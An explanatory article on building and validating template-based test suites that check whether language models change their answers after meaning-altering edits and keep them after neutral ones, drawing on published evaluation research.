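# Testing whether language models notice edits that change the meaning: building and validating template-based test suites

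## What a critical-edit test is

A critical-edit test measures whether a language model takes account of the words that determine the answer to a question. The tester gives the model a short text and a question, then makes a small edit to the text and asks the same question again. Some edits reverse the correct answer, and others leave it unchanged. A model that responds to the text's meaning should change its answer after the first kind of edit and keep it after the second.

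Take a line from a set of workplace rules, with the question "Is a worker allowed to leave without reporting?", meaning a worker who has been hurt:

| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All staff must report injuries before leaving the site. | No |
| Critical edit | All staff may report injuries before leaving the site. | Yes |
| Neutral edit | Before leaving the site, all staff must report injuries. | No |

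Swapping "must" for "may" is a *critical edit*, a small change to the text that changes the correct answer. Moving the phrase about leaving is a *neutral edit*, which changes the text but not the correct answer, so it serves as a control. A *pair* is an original text and one edited version, with the same question asked about both.

*Sensitivity* is the share of critical edits after which the model changes its answer, and *invariance* is the share of neutral edits after which it keeps its answer. Neither number is very informative alone, because a program that always prints "no" has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, while one that switches its answer whenever the text changes has perfect sensitivity and zero invariance.

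To produce many pairs, the designer turns the sentence into a *template*, a text with gaps: "All {GROUP} must report {INCIDENT} before leaving the {PLACE}." Each gap is a *slot*, and each word or phrase that can go into it is a *filler*. Four groups, five incidents and five places yield 100 originals, and changing "must" to "may" in each one produces its critical edit.

American drafting guidance supports the change of answer. The federal *Plain Language Guide Series* reserves "must" for an obligation and "may" for a discretionary action, and the Office of the Federal Register also explains "may" as discretion to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, however, distinguishes "permissible" acts, which are not forbidden, from "optional" acts, which are neither forbidden nor required. Reporting is already permissible under the original rule, since staff may do whatever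 they must do. Strictly, then, "may report" does not rule out a duty to report that comes from somewhere else. The answer "yes" depends on the ordinary reading, in which such a rule leaves the decision to the worker. Until other people have checked it, even this simple edit has only an *intended label*, the designer's own statement of how the edit affects the correct answer.

### Why accuracy hides the failure

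Suppose the original sentence is in an ordinary test set and the model correctly answers "no". The answer counts towards accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, but the model can reach it without using the word "must". Employers nearly always require injury reports, and a model that has learned this from its training text can give the usual answer whatever the wording of the sentence. A test set drawn from real rulebooks will rarely expose this, because those rulebooks rarely make injury reports optional. If 95 of 100 rules in the set are obligations, a program that always prints "no" scores 95%.

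*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) documented a case of this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of its words. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge", but the shortcut still predicts that it does. Word overlap is a *surface cue* here, a feature that lets a model predict the right answer without understanding the sentences. The cue worked well in the training data, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it.

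The four models trained on that data did well on its standard test set. On new items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would have given 50%. BERT, then among the best models available, scored 0% on items that swapped the subject and object. Scores that far below guessing suggest that the models were consistently applying a rule.

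Those models date from the 2010s, but newer models also sometimes answer without regard to the text. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, made a second version of a football-transfer database with false entries for facts a model is likely to know, such as a country's capital or a player's citizenship. They used 214 templates to generate questions about both versions and told the models to use only the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, lost no accuracy on the altered tables when the answer was in one row. It lost 10.13 percentage points when it had to connect several tables, and 18.92 when it also had to order events, count or compare. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, from Google, lost only 5.4 points on the hardest questions. Accuracy on the true tables, the only figure an ordinary benchmark would report, does not show these losses. Wang and Liu also read the explanations behind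 the changed answers and found that many relied on real-world facts over the values in the table, which is good evidence that memory caused at least part of the gap. They did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, which might have reduced the gap.

Neutral edits can also lower accuracy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test that added a red herring, or distracting information, to graduate economics problems while leaving each problem and its answer intact. Accuracy fell by about twelve percentage points, both for models that reason at length by default and for models that do not.

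### Where the method comes from

Software testers have long compared a program's outputs with each other when the correct output is hard to establish. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, a tester cannot easily confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest path from x to y must be as long as the shortest path from y to x, so the program has a fault if it returns different lengths for the two directions. In another example, from *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025), a search for "software" should return more results than a search for "software testing".

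Researchers have since defined many such relations for language tasks. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 of them from 44 papers. The most common type requires equivalent answers before and after the edit, as with a neutral edit. The next most common requires different answers, as with a critical edit such as swapping "before" and "after" in a question. They ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 of the relations, and the models violated the relation in 18% of tests on average.

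Two of their other results matter more to anyone building a suite. They inspected 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most frequent cause of a false alarm was an automatic edit that had changed the text too much or too little. For example, one misspelling routine turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and the test still required the same answer. In roughly 27% of tests, the relation held but the model's answer to the unedited text was wrong, so a test that only compares answers with each other will pass a model that is consistently wrong.

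*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combined these ideas in CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems one ability at a time. CheckList has three types of test. The examples below come from sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative, and the failure rates are those of Google's commercial system in late 2019.

| Test type | What the tester expects | Example | Failure rate |
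|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A known answer to a simple item | "I didn't love the food." is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | The same answer after a harmless change | Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A shift in a known direction, or none against it | Adding "You are lame." must not make the score more positive | 34.6% |

A neutral edit is an invariance test. A critical edit is a strict kind of directional test, in which the answer must change to one particular new value. Because the designer of a template knows the correct answer to each text, every item can also serve as a minimum functionality test. This catches a model that is consistently wrong but still satisfies Cho and colleagues' relations.

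CheckList also found failures on negation that accuracy on a standard test set had not revealed. BERT and a successor, RoBERTa, correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film reviews in that set that contained negation. On template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When a neutral remark separated the negation from the word it governs ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great"), the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%.

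Racharak and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of their examples of an edit that should reverse the answer changes "common" to "not uncommon" in the question "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" The two negatives nearly cancel, so most readers would give both questions the same answer. The test would therefore fail a model that understood the edited question and kept its answer.

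The critical-edit test most closely resembles the contrast set. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to slightly alter items from an existing test set, usually so that the correct answer changed. One original item says that an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once" NASA picked her. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. The researchers scored models by consistency, which gives credit for a set only if the model is right on the original and every altered version.

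Across ten datasets, the models Gardner and colleagues tested scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the altered items than on the original test sets. On the dataset about the order of events, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 63.3%, and consistency was 40.6%. They also tested people on four of the datasets. People's scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, less than the models' scores on the same four, which suggests that the models' drops there were not simply due to harder items. No human score is given for the reading test that involves arithmetic, where the models' drop was largest. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's boundary between answers is in the wrong place, but passing a handful of altered items cannot show that the boundary is correct everywhere nearby.

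### What templates buy and what they cost

Gardner and colleagues had people write the alterations because they thought a rule that reliably changes the correct answer usually requires a program that can already do the task. A template avoids this problem because its rule only has to work in one sentence frame. For example, changing "must" to "may" can have the same effect whether the sentence is about injuries at a site or spills in a laboratory. A person can then judge the frame once and use that judgement to answer a hundred pairs, as long as none of the words inserted into the frame makes it wrong.

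Templates save a lot of labour. Most of the contrast sets took one to three minutes per item, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. McCoy and colleagues generated a thousand items from each of 30 templates. In a two-hour trial by Ribeiro and colleagues, participants with templates and suggested fillers produced an average of 198 items per test, against 7.3 for participants working unaided. Most of the increase in bugs found, however, came from telling participants which language abilities to test. Unaided participants found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, those given only a list of abilities found 5.5, and those given the templates as well found 6.2.

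Templates also let test writers control everything except the edit. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly be either subject or object of their verbs, so no item resembled "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without analysing the grammar. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in the relevant constructions, so a failure could not come from an unfamiliar word. Sentences collected from real documents seldom allow either precaution.

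Templates produce artificial text with little variety. A thousand sentences from one template are close to one observation repeated a thousand times, and they are weak evidence of how a model handles "must" in the middle of a long contract. The template's wording can also strongly affect the score. In *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025), a test built on clinical guidelines, models scored between 14% and 57% on one template about when a sick child should return for follow-up, and between 50% and 90% on one about symptoms. Those two templates test different facts, so wording explains only part of the difference, but scores also varied substantially among templates of the same question type. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports a starker effect from a test in which models rated places on qualities such as intelligence. When the prompt reversed the rating scale, refusals by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna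 to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61%. A suite with a single template would have shown that the model either rarely refuses or mostly refuses, depending on which version the designer wrote. Using several templates for each edit, and scoring each template separately, shows how much the results depend on wording.

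## Choosing edits that must change the answer

Whether an edit is critical depends on the question. In the rule about reporting injuries, changing "must" to "may" reverses the answer to "Is a worker allowed to leave without reporting?" but does not affect the answer to "What kind of event does the rule concern?", which is still "injuries". The edit also changes the answer to "What must staff report?" from "injuries" to "nothing", because the edited rule no longer obliges staff to report anything. This change is easier to miss because the question seems to be about injuries and the word "injuries" is still in the rule.

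Let A(t, q) be the correct answer to question q about text t, and let e(t) be the text after the edit. The edit is critical for q if A(e(t), q) ≠ A(t, q), and neutral if they are equal. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition to study LLM judges, which are language models that grade or label text. It requires the condition to hold for every text under study, which for a template means every combination of fillers. In one of its examples, making a sentence more formal is neutral if the judge is deciding whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but critical if the judge is assessing tone.

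Words that seem likely to change the answer to a question often don't. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) examined 647 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets where an adverb such as "almost" appeared within 100 characters of the answer. The answer depended on the adverb for only one of them.

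The same edit can also be critical far more often in one task than in another. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o apply a fixed list of edits to several existing test sets, then asked people to label the results again. Swapping two people or things in a sentence changed the correct label in 82% of items about whom a pronoun refers to, but in only 33% of items about whether the last line of a dialogue contradicts the earlier ones. Negation changed it in 41% to 53% of items, depending on the task. The edits were not chosen to target particular questions, so these figures show roughly how often an edit is critical by chance.

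The size of an edit also doesn't show whether the answer should change. One of Otmakhova and colleagues' edits rewrites a school maths problem in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but the answer stays 17 miles. In another problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school team, and the question is how many students are not. The answer is 17, but inserting "not" before "on a school team" changes it to 7.

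### The main families of edit

The table gives one example from each of eight families that are common in existing suites.

| Family | Edit | Question | Answer | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The bridge is open → is not open to lorries. | Can a lorry cross? | Yes → No | The sentence denies what it asserted |
| Quantifier | Inspectors opened all → only some of the crates. | Did they open every crate? | Yes → No | Some crates now fall outside the claim |
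| Modal verb | Visitors must → may sign the register. | Is a visitor free not to sign? | No → Yes | A duty becomes a choice |
| Swapped roles | Dana sued Marek. → Marek sued Dana. | Who brought the case? | Dana → Marek | The same verb has a new subject |
| Number or unit | The tank holds 40 → 400 litres. | Will 60 litres fit? | No → Yes | The number crosses the value in the question |
| Order in time | The alarm rang before → after the guard left. | Which came first? | The alarm → The guard's exit | The two events trade places |
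| Condition | Members can borrow tools. → Members can borrow tools only after a safety course. | Can a member who has not taken the course borrow a drill? | Yes → No | The case in the question fails the new condition |
| Hedge | The drug may shorten → shortens the illness. | Given this text, is the benefit certain? | No → Yes | A possibility becomes a fact |

Each family of edits can fail to change the answer in a different way. Swapping roles does nothing if the verb is symmetrical, because "Dana married Marek" and "Marek married Dana" describe the same wedding. Changing 40 litres to 50 would not change the answer about 60 litres, and changing 500 grams to 0.5 kilograms leaves the quantity the same. An added condition matters only if the question describes a case that fails it. For example, a member who has taken the safety course can borrow the drill under both versions. Removing a hedge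 changes the answer if the question is about certainty, as it is for Chen and colleagues' judges, but not if the question is which illness the drug treats.

The quantifier "some" is awkward because it has two readings. In logic, "some teenagers" is compatible with "all teenagers", but in conversation it usually suggests "not all". In its survey of earlier datasets, *LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) includes an item that follows the conversational reading, with "All teenagers criticize Guy" labelled as contradicting "Some teenagers criticize Guy". Under the logical reading, the first sentence implies the second. Writing "only some" avoids the problem.

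An edit can negate a sentence without using the word "not". Schlegel and colleagues also used "almost scored" and "lacked the nerve to score", both of which mean there was no goal. Varying the expression helps keep "not" from becoming a surface cue. Some weaker forms are unsuitable for yes/no questions, though. Otmakhova and colleagues' list includes "They were seldom afraid of the robots", which gives no clear yes or no answer to "Were they afraid of the robots?"

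Negating the question instead of the text creates a different difficulty, because the designer can specify a wrong answer but no single right one. "What is not the capital of Spain?" rules out Madrid and accepts any other city. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 126,756 pairs of this kind by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" according to grammatical rules. An LLM judge then rejected 17% of them, mostly because the negation did not simply deny the original proposition. "Never" accounted for 84% of those failures, since "What is never the capital of India?" introduces a question about time. The judge was strict, and the three researchers who checked a sample were unanimous on only 71% of the "never" items. Still, their program had already confirmed that each negation was in the right place, which was not enough to establish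 what the sentence meant.

### Deriving both answers by rule

A designer can avoid guessing the answers by generating the facts first and the text afterwards. Schlegel and colleagues did this with reports of fictitious football matches. Their program lists the events of a match, with a player and a distance for each goal, and then turns each event into a sentence. Suppose Naomi Daniel scores from 26 metres and Amanda Collins from 23. To answer "Who scored the farthest goal?", the program finds the goal with the largest distance and returns its scorer, Daniel. Changing "curled in a goal" to "almost curled in a goal" removes Daniel's goal from the list, so the same calculation returns Collins.

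If the program had put "almost" into the sentence about Collins, the answer would have stayed the same. For this question, it has to edit the farthest goal, and other types of question impose other constraints. The rule for the edit is simple because all the expressions in the set mean that the event didn't happen, which *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (2024) writes as a logical formula. When crowd workers answered 100 of the edited passages, 87% of their answers matched the calculated ones. Some of the mismatches may be the workers' mistakes, but the calculated answers could also be wrong.

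Legal and workplace rules suit the same approach. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, translate criminal statutes into logical constraints and apply them to the facts of a case with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can hold together. A change to the facts should alter whether they satisfy the constraints if and only if it is legally material. The system was built to decide cases, but a test designer could use the same principle to label pairs. If a theft becomes a more serious offence above $5,000, for example, changing the amount from $2,000 to $4,000 is not a critical edit for a question about the category of offence.

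A simpler method is to write the label into the template, as Tarunesh and colleagues did for 363 templates with about a thousand examples each. One of their examples pairs "Robin and Mary are from Ukraine and Chile respectively" with "Robin is from Chile" and is labeled "contradict". If a template like this has a slot for each country, the label is correct only when the two countries differ. With "Chile" in both slots, the second sentence is true and the label is wrong. The method does not check that a template's label is correct for every example it produces.

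### Where the rule changes nothing

Even a correct rule can give the same answer twice. Take the template "A team must have at least {N} members to enter. The Herons have {K} members", with the question "Do the Herons meet the size requirement?" Changing "at least" to "at most" seems to reverse the requirement. With N set to 3, the answers are:

| Size of the team | At least 3 | At most 3 | More than 3 | Fewer than 3 |
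|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Changing "at least three" to "at most three" changes the answer for teams of two and four but not for a team of three. Changing it to "more than three" changes the answer only for the team of three. Changing it to "fewer than three" changes the answer for every team size, because each phrase covers exactly the cases that the other leaves out. An exact complement like this is the safest choice when one exists.

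Inserting "not" into the maths problem about the class can also leave the answer unchanged. If half the girls and half the boys were on a team, 12 students would be on it and 12 would not, so the answer would be 12 with or without the "not".

Software testers call this the equivalent mutant problem. A mutant is a copy of a program with a small deliberate fault, which they use to see whether their tests notice, and an equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original. Studies cited in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) put the share of equivalent mutants between 4% and 39%. No procedure can identify all of them, because, as *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) explains, the general question of whether two programs are equivalent is undecidable. Templates are easier to deal with. A template with a fixed list of fillers has a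 finite number of combinations, and a short program can check them all:

1. For each combination, calculate the answer to the original text and the answer to the edited text separately. Do not obtain the second by reversing the first.
2. Discard the combination if either text lacks a single correct answer.
3. Discard it if the two answers are the same.
4. Store both answers with the pair, and count the discards by reason.

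With N from 2 to 4 and K from 1 to 5, the team template has 15 combinations, and the check removes the three in which N equals K. A careless reader is most likely to make a mistake in these boundary cases. The designer can restore them with the "more than" edit, which changes the answer only when N equals K.

The second step is easy to underestimate. Consider "The contract goes to the lowest bidder. Ash bids {A}, Birch bids {B} and Cole bids {C}", with "lowest" changed to "highest". Five possible amounts per slot give 125 combinations. For "How much is the winning bid?", the edit changes the answer in all but the five combinations where all three bids are equal, which leaves 120. For "Who wins the contract?", only 60 are usable, because any two equal bids tie for either lowest or highest, so at least one version of the text has no single winner.

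Designers who apply several edits in a row should compare each result with the original text as well as the previous step. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) stacked up to ten one-word changes, such as "max" to "min", and found that successive changes sometimes undid each other.

The check relies only on the designer's rule, which may misrepresent ordinary English. A program that treats "some" as meaning "not all" will mark every change from "all" to "some" as critical, even if readers disagree.

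### Edits whose effect is disputed

Some edits have no agreed answer. One example is replacing a common noun with a technical term, and Ismailov and Asanova treat their own change from "characters" to "phonemes" as a grey zone. Another is giving the same thing a more precise name, as when "aerosols" becomes "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". Chen and colleagues intended such edits to be neutral in their study of LLM judges. But on a batch of 46 lengthened sentences, one annotator judged in 32 cases that the edit changed how much the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never did. This probably wasn't carelessness, since the same annotator agreed with the others on about 88% of the main batch. The researchers had decided in advance to require 75% agreement, so they reported this type of edit as "not measurable" and left it out of the scores.

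A designer can drop such pairs or report them separately. Dropping is right if the edit has damaged the text. Otmakhova and colleagues rejected a maths problem in which "blue birds" had become "sprat birds", with "sprat" used as a made-up word, because nobody could then say how many of the birds were blue. Separate reporting is better if competent readers understand both texts and still disagree, because dropping those pairs would leave only clear cases, and readers could easily mistake a high score on them for sensitivity to wording in general. In software testing, *LLMorpheus* (2024) has an "unknown" class for mutants whose effect on correctness the researchers could not determine. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) similarly separates six unambiguous families of legal edit from a second tier.

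Disputed pairs should not count towards sensitivity or invariance, because both measures need a correct answer. The designer can still report their flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's answer changes, to describe how the model interprets them. The designer must sort the pairs before testing any model, because otherwise they could explain away a model's failures by declaring those pairs disputed.

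## Writing templates and filling them

An edit that works in one sentence can be ambiguous in another, so the designer has to write the template, the question and the edits together. For example, a designer might want three critical edits to the rule "All {GROUP} must report {INCIDENT} before leaving the {PLACE}": "must" to "may", "must" to "need not", and "before" to "after". "All drivers need not report injuries" can mean that no driver has to report them, or only that some drivers don't. Deleting "all" from the template removes the ambiguity. The question "Is a driver allowed to leave without reporting?" also has no clear answer when "before" becomes "after", because drivers can leave first but still have to report. A better question is "Is a driver with an injury to report allowed to leave the depot before reporting it?"

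With one set of fillers and two neutral edits, the template now gives six texts:

| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Drivers must report injuries before leaving the depot. | No |
| Critical | Drivers may report injuries before leaving the depot. | Yes |
| Critical | Drivers need not report injuries before leaving the depot. | Yes |
| Critical | Drivers must report injuries after leaving the depot. | Yes |
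| Neutral | Before leaving the depot, drivers must report injuries. | No |
| Neutral | Drivers must report injuries before they leave the depot. | No |

### Filling the slots

A filler has to fit the grammar of every sentence it appears in, including the question. "Drivers" in the text becomes "a driver" in the question, "injuries" becomes "an injury", and "staff" becomes "a member of staff", so the program should store both forms of each filler.

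Fillers also have to make sense. "Drivers must report fires before leaving the depot" is grammatical, but a sensible person would leave a burning depot before reporting the fire, so a model that says to leave first may still have interpreted "must" correctly. In "Drivers must report colleagues", the filler changes the meaning of "report" from giving notice of something to making a complaint.

Some slots need linked fillers. For questions about cause and effect, Tarunesh and colleagues used pairs of verbs such as "lend" and "borrow", where one person's action implies the other's. In one item, they inferred "Ruth learnt mathematics from Fiona" from "Fiona taught mathematics to Ruth". Their annotators accepted this inference, although a person can be taught mathematics without learning it.

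For each version, the program stores whether reporting is a duty and whether it must happen before or after leaving, and computes the answer from these two facts. The answer is "no" only if reporting is a duty and must come before leaving. The program then runs the four-step check described earlier and also discards any neutral edit that changes the answer.

The last step is to remove badly formed text. A program can find empty slots, repeated words and "a" before a vowel. It will miss sentences that are grammatical but don't make sense, so a person should read several examples from each template. A language model can help with this reading, but its judgements need checking too.

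Ten of the 100 possible combinations of group, incident and place are enough if the designer chooses them so that each incident and each place appears twice. Twenty templates with ten sets of fillers each make 200 originals. Each original has three critical and two neutral versions, which adds 1,000 texts and brings the total to 1,200. The suite then has 600 critical pairs and 400 neutral ones.

Tarunesh and colleagues wrote 363 templates in about 40 hours, or roughly seven minutes each. They began by listing what each ability involves. For spatial reasoning, the list included relative position, compass directions and comparisons of distance. They then wrote several templates for each entry by adding statements, reordering them or changing how a number was written. One researcher wrote the templates and the others checked them.

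The choice of fillers can affect the results. In one template, a model's score on items with the word "politician" was 0.02 for male names and 0.35 for female names, while its score on items with "engineer" was close to zero for both. Recording the fillers with each answer lets the tester find such differences later.

### Keeping "not" from giving the answer away

A template design fails if a program can answer every item correctly by checking for a single word. In one such design, every original has the form "Visitors are allowed to use the {ROOM}", the critical edit inserts "not" before "allowed", and the neutral edit replaces "allowed" with "permitted". The question is "Can a visitor use the {ROOM}?" A program that prints "no" when it finds "not", and "yes" otherwise, has perfect sensitivity and perfect invariance even though it ignores every other word.

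Running the edit backwards doesn't fix this. Starting from "not allowed" and deleting "not" produces the same two sentences with the same answers. The suite also needs texts in which "not" goes with "yes":

| Text | Correct answer | Answer from the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors are allowed to use the gym. | Yes | Yes |
| Visitors are not allowed to use the gym. | No | No |
| Visitors are banned from using the gym. | No | Yes |
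| Visitors are not banned from using the gym. | Yes | No |

The rule now gets two of the four texts right. The texts form six pairs, four critical and two neutral. The rule's answer changes on only two of the critical pairs, so its sensitivity is 50%. Its answer also changes on both neutral pairs ("not allowed" and "banned", "allowed" and "not banned"), so its invariance is zero. Sentence length doesn't predict the answer either, because each correct answer has one seven-word sentence and one eight-word sentence.

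Running edits in both directions solves a different problem. If every original has the answer "no", so does every neutral version, and a model that leans towards "no" will get high invariance without reading anything. The designer can avoid this by starting half the templates from a duty and half from a freedom, such as "Drivers may report injuries before leaving the depot", with critical edits that impose the duty. The 1,200 texts then divide evenly:

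| Texts | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 100 | 100 |
| Critical versions | 300 | 300 |
| Neutral versions | 200 | 200 |

A published test had a milder form of the "not" problem. It gave a claim and a reason, and asked which of two statements connected them. In one item, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The right choice was "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and the wrong one was "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT scored 77% in its best run, three points below untrained people. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found that "not" appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of items, and that choosing that statement was right in 61% of those items. Other common words gave weaker hints. When Niven and Kao removed the claim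 and the reason, which made the task impossible to solve properly, BERT still reached 71%.

Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct choice reversed, so that every statement was right once and wrong once. BERT, trained on the original items, scored 53% at best on the new test, barely better than guessing. They also report that training on the negated items brought scores back above chance, because the models learned patterns that combined words in the claim with words in the statements. Balancing single words therefore doesn't rule out cues that depend on two words together.

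Varying the form of negation also helps here. According to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), the usual tests cover little beyond "not", "n't" and "never", although English also negates with parts of words ("careless"), verbs such as "forbid" and "deny", and phrases such as "no longer". The designer can also put "not" where it doesn't affect the answer, as in "Visitors are allowed to use the gym, which is not heated." Tarunesh and colleagues balanced "not" between items where the second sentence follows from the first and items where it contradicts the first. This exposed models that tended to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appeared.

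Before testing any model, the designer should score a few crude rules on the suite. For the six texts about drivers, length doesn't help predict the answer, because each answer has two texts of eight words and one of nine. But answering "no" whenever a text contains "must" gets five of the six right, so other templates need to pair "must" with "yes" more often. Running a model on the questions alone is also useful, as Niven and Kao did with their statements. If it does much better than guessing, the questions contain clues to the answers.

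### Crossing contexts with continuations

Some tests measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence after a given context, instead of asking a question. This favors common sentences, because a model may assign "Tom finishes early" a higher probability than "Tom finishes late" whatever the context.

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova et al., 2025) handles this by changing both the context and the target sentence. The framework, first released in 2024, tests basic knowledge of the world, including social interactions (helping or hindering) and spatial relations (left or right). Each item has two slightly different contexts and two slightly different target sentences, and each target fits one of the contexts. The templates have slots for people, objects and places, so many items can test the same concept.

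An invented example shows why the crossing works. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Context | "Tom finishes early" | "Tom finishes late" |
|---|---|---|
| Priya helps Tom pack. | 8% | 2% |
| Priya hinders Tom's packing. | 5% | 3% |

The model prefers "early" in both rows. A test with only the first context would mark that answer right, even for a model that ignored Priya. With both contexts, a model that always prefers "early" gets one right and one wrong.

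Comparing the figures within each column removes the advantage completely. The score of target T in context C can be written as log P(T | C) = g(T) + f(T, C), where g is how likely the sentence is in general and f is how well it fits the context. Subtracting the target's score in one context from its score in the other cancels g(T) and leaves only the difference in fit. The model in the table assigns "early" a higher probability when Priya helps and "late" a higher probability when she hinders, so it has used the context correctly despite its general preference. A model that ignored the context would have two identical figures in each column.

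The same reasoning applies to yes/no questions, where the original and the critical edit are the contexts and "yes" and "no" are the targets. A general preference for "yes" raises its probability for both texts, so the change in that probability from one text to the other is more informative than its value for either text alone.

The first EWoK dataset has 4,374 items in 11 areas of knowledge, and a study of human ratings collected 12,480 measurements. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 downloadable models with between 1.3 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. All 20 models did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date, but the large differences between areas are still a good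 reason to score each kind of edit separately.

### Editing the meaning instead of the words

A template limits the suite to sentences the designer has thought of. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, start from existing sentences instead and edit a diagram of their meaning. Their method has four steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a graph. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph links the event "bite" to the snake as the biter and the tiger as the bitten.
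2. A program changes the graph by a fixed rule, for example by swapping the two animals.
3. A language model turns the new graph back into a sentence: "The tiger bites the snake."
4. A second model judges whether the new sentence contradicts the old one. The program keeps it only if the judgement is "contradiction" with more than 90% confidence.

Besides swapping roles, the rules negate part of the sentence, replace a word with its opposite or with a more general word, or delete something. The last step filters out many of the resulting sentences. The five rules produced five sentences from "I'm happy that things are going so well", and the filter kept only two. Deleting "I" produced "Happy things are going so well", which the filter rejected because the second model gave a 96.2% probability that it followed from the original.

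Two people checked 200 of the surviving pairs and judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them, depending on the annotator and the source of the sentences. This is good evidence that the edits that passed the filter changed the meaning, but not that they would change the answer to a given question. The edits were also messier than those made with a template. The annotators found the new sentence less fluent in 34% to 45% of cases, and some rules damaged names. One turned "David Willetts" into "David Blankts", and a role swap produced "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold". If a model's answer changes after an edit like that, the tester can't tell whether the new meaning or the damaged wording caused it. Clumsy wording could also become a surface cue, since only the edited texts have it.

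Li and colleagues used the pairs to test 29 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Each item had an original sentence, a genuine paraphrase and an edited version. The edited version usually shared more words with the original than the paraphrase did, but a good model should still place the paraphrase closer. The table gives the share of cases in which the models placed the edited version at least as close:

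| Edit | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Opposite word | 30.96% |
| Negation | 29.17% |
| Swapped roles | 20.84% |
| Deleted detail | 10.33% |
| More general word | 8.69% |

The models did worst on the two edits that most directly reverse a statement. Results on a popular general benchmark predicted performance on this test poorly. Of these 29 models, the one that ranked highest on the benchmark came 19th on this test, and the top model here, sentence-t5-large, had ranked 16th on the benchmark.

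Templates are usually better for a small suite because the designer controls every word. Graph editing is more useful when the texts must come from real documents, provided someone then writes the questions and checks the answers.

### How many wordings a suite needs

Rewording a template can change the result as much as changing the model. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took 14 templates from existing tests of social bias and wrote 90 variations by hand, changing features such as tense, punctuation, or active and passive voice. A small group of experts reviewed the variations. In one test, a model judged the emotional tone of sentences that differed only in a gendered word, such as "my son" or "my daughter". Of the 40 rewordings in this test, 13 led to a different conclusion about bias. Nine removed a significant difference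 between the sexes, three created one, and one reversed the direction of the difference.

The effect was largest in a test of which personality traits a model associates with men. The test used a single template, "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", and measured the share of traits that the model linked more strongly to male words than to female ones:

| Wording | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
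| is (original) | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| was | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| can be described as | 6.09% | 2.74% |
| Average of four rewordings | 52.50% | 55.27% |

The average for negative traits is 162% above the original figure. One measure of bias rose by 127% in a test of toxic language detection, and another fell by 81% in a test of natural language inference, though only from 0.037 to 0.007. The models were versions of RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. Seshadri and colleagues required only that the rewordings be similar in meaning. Switching between "was" and "is" changes what a sentence claims, so part of the variation may come from differences in meaning.

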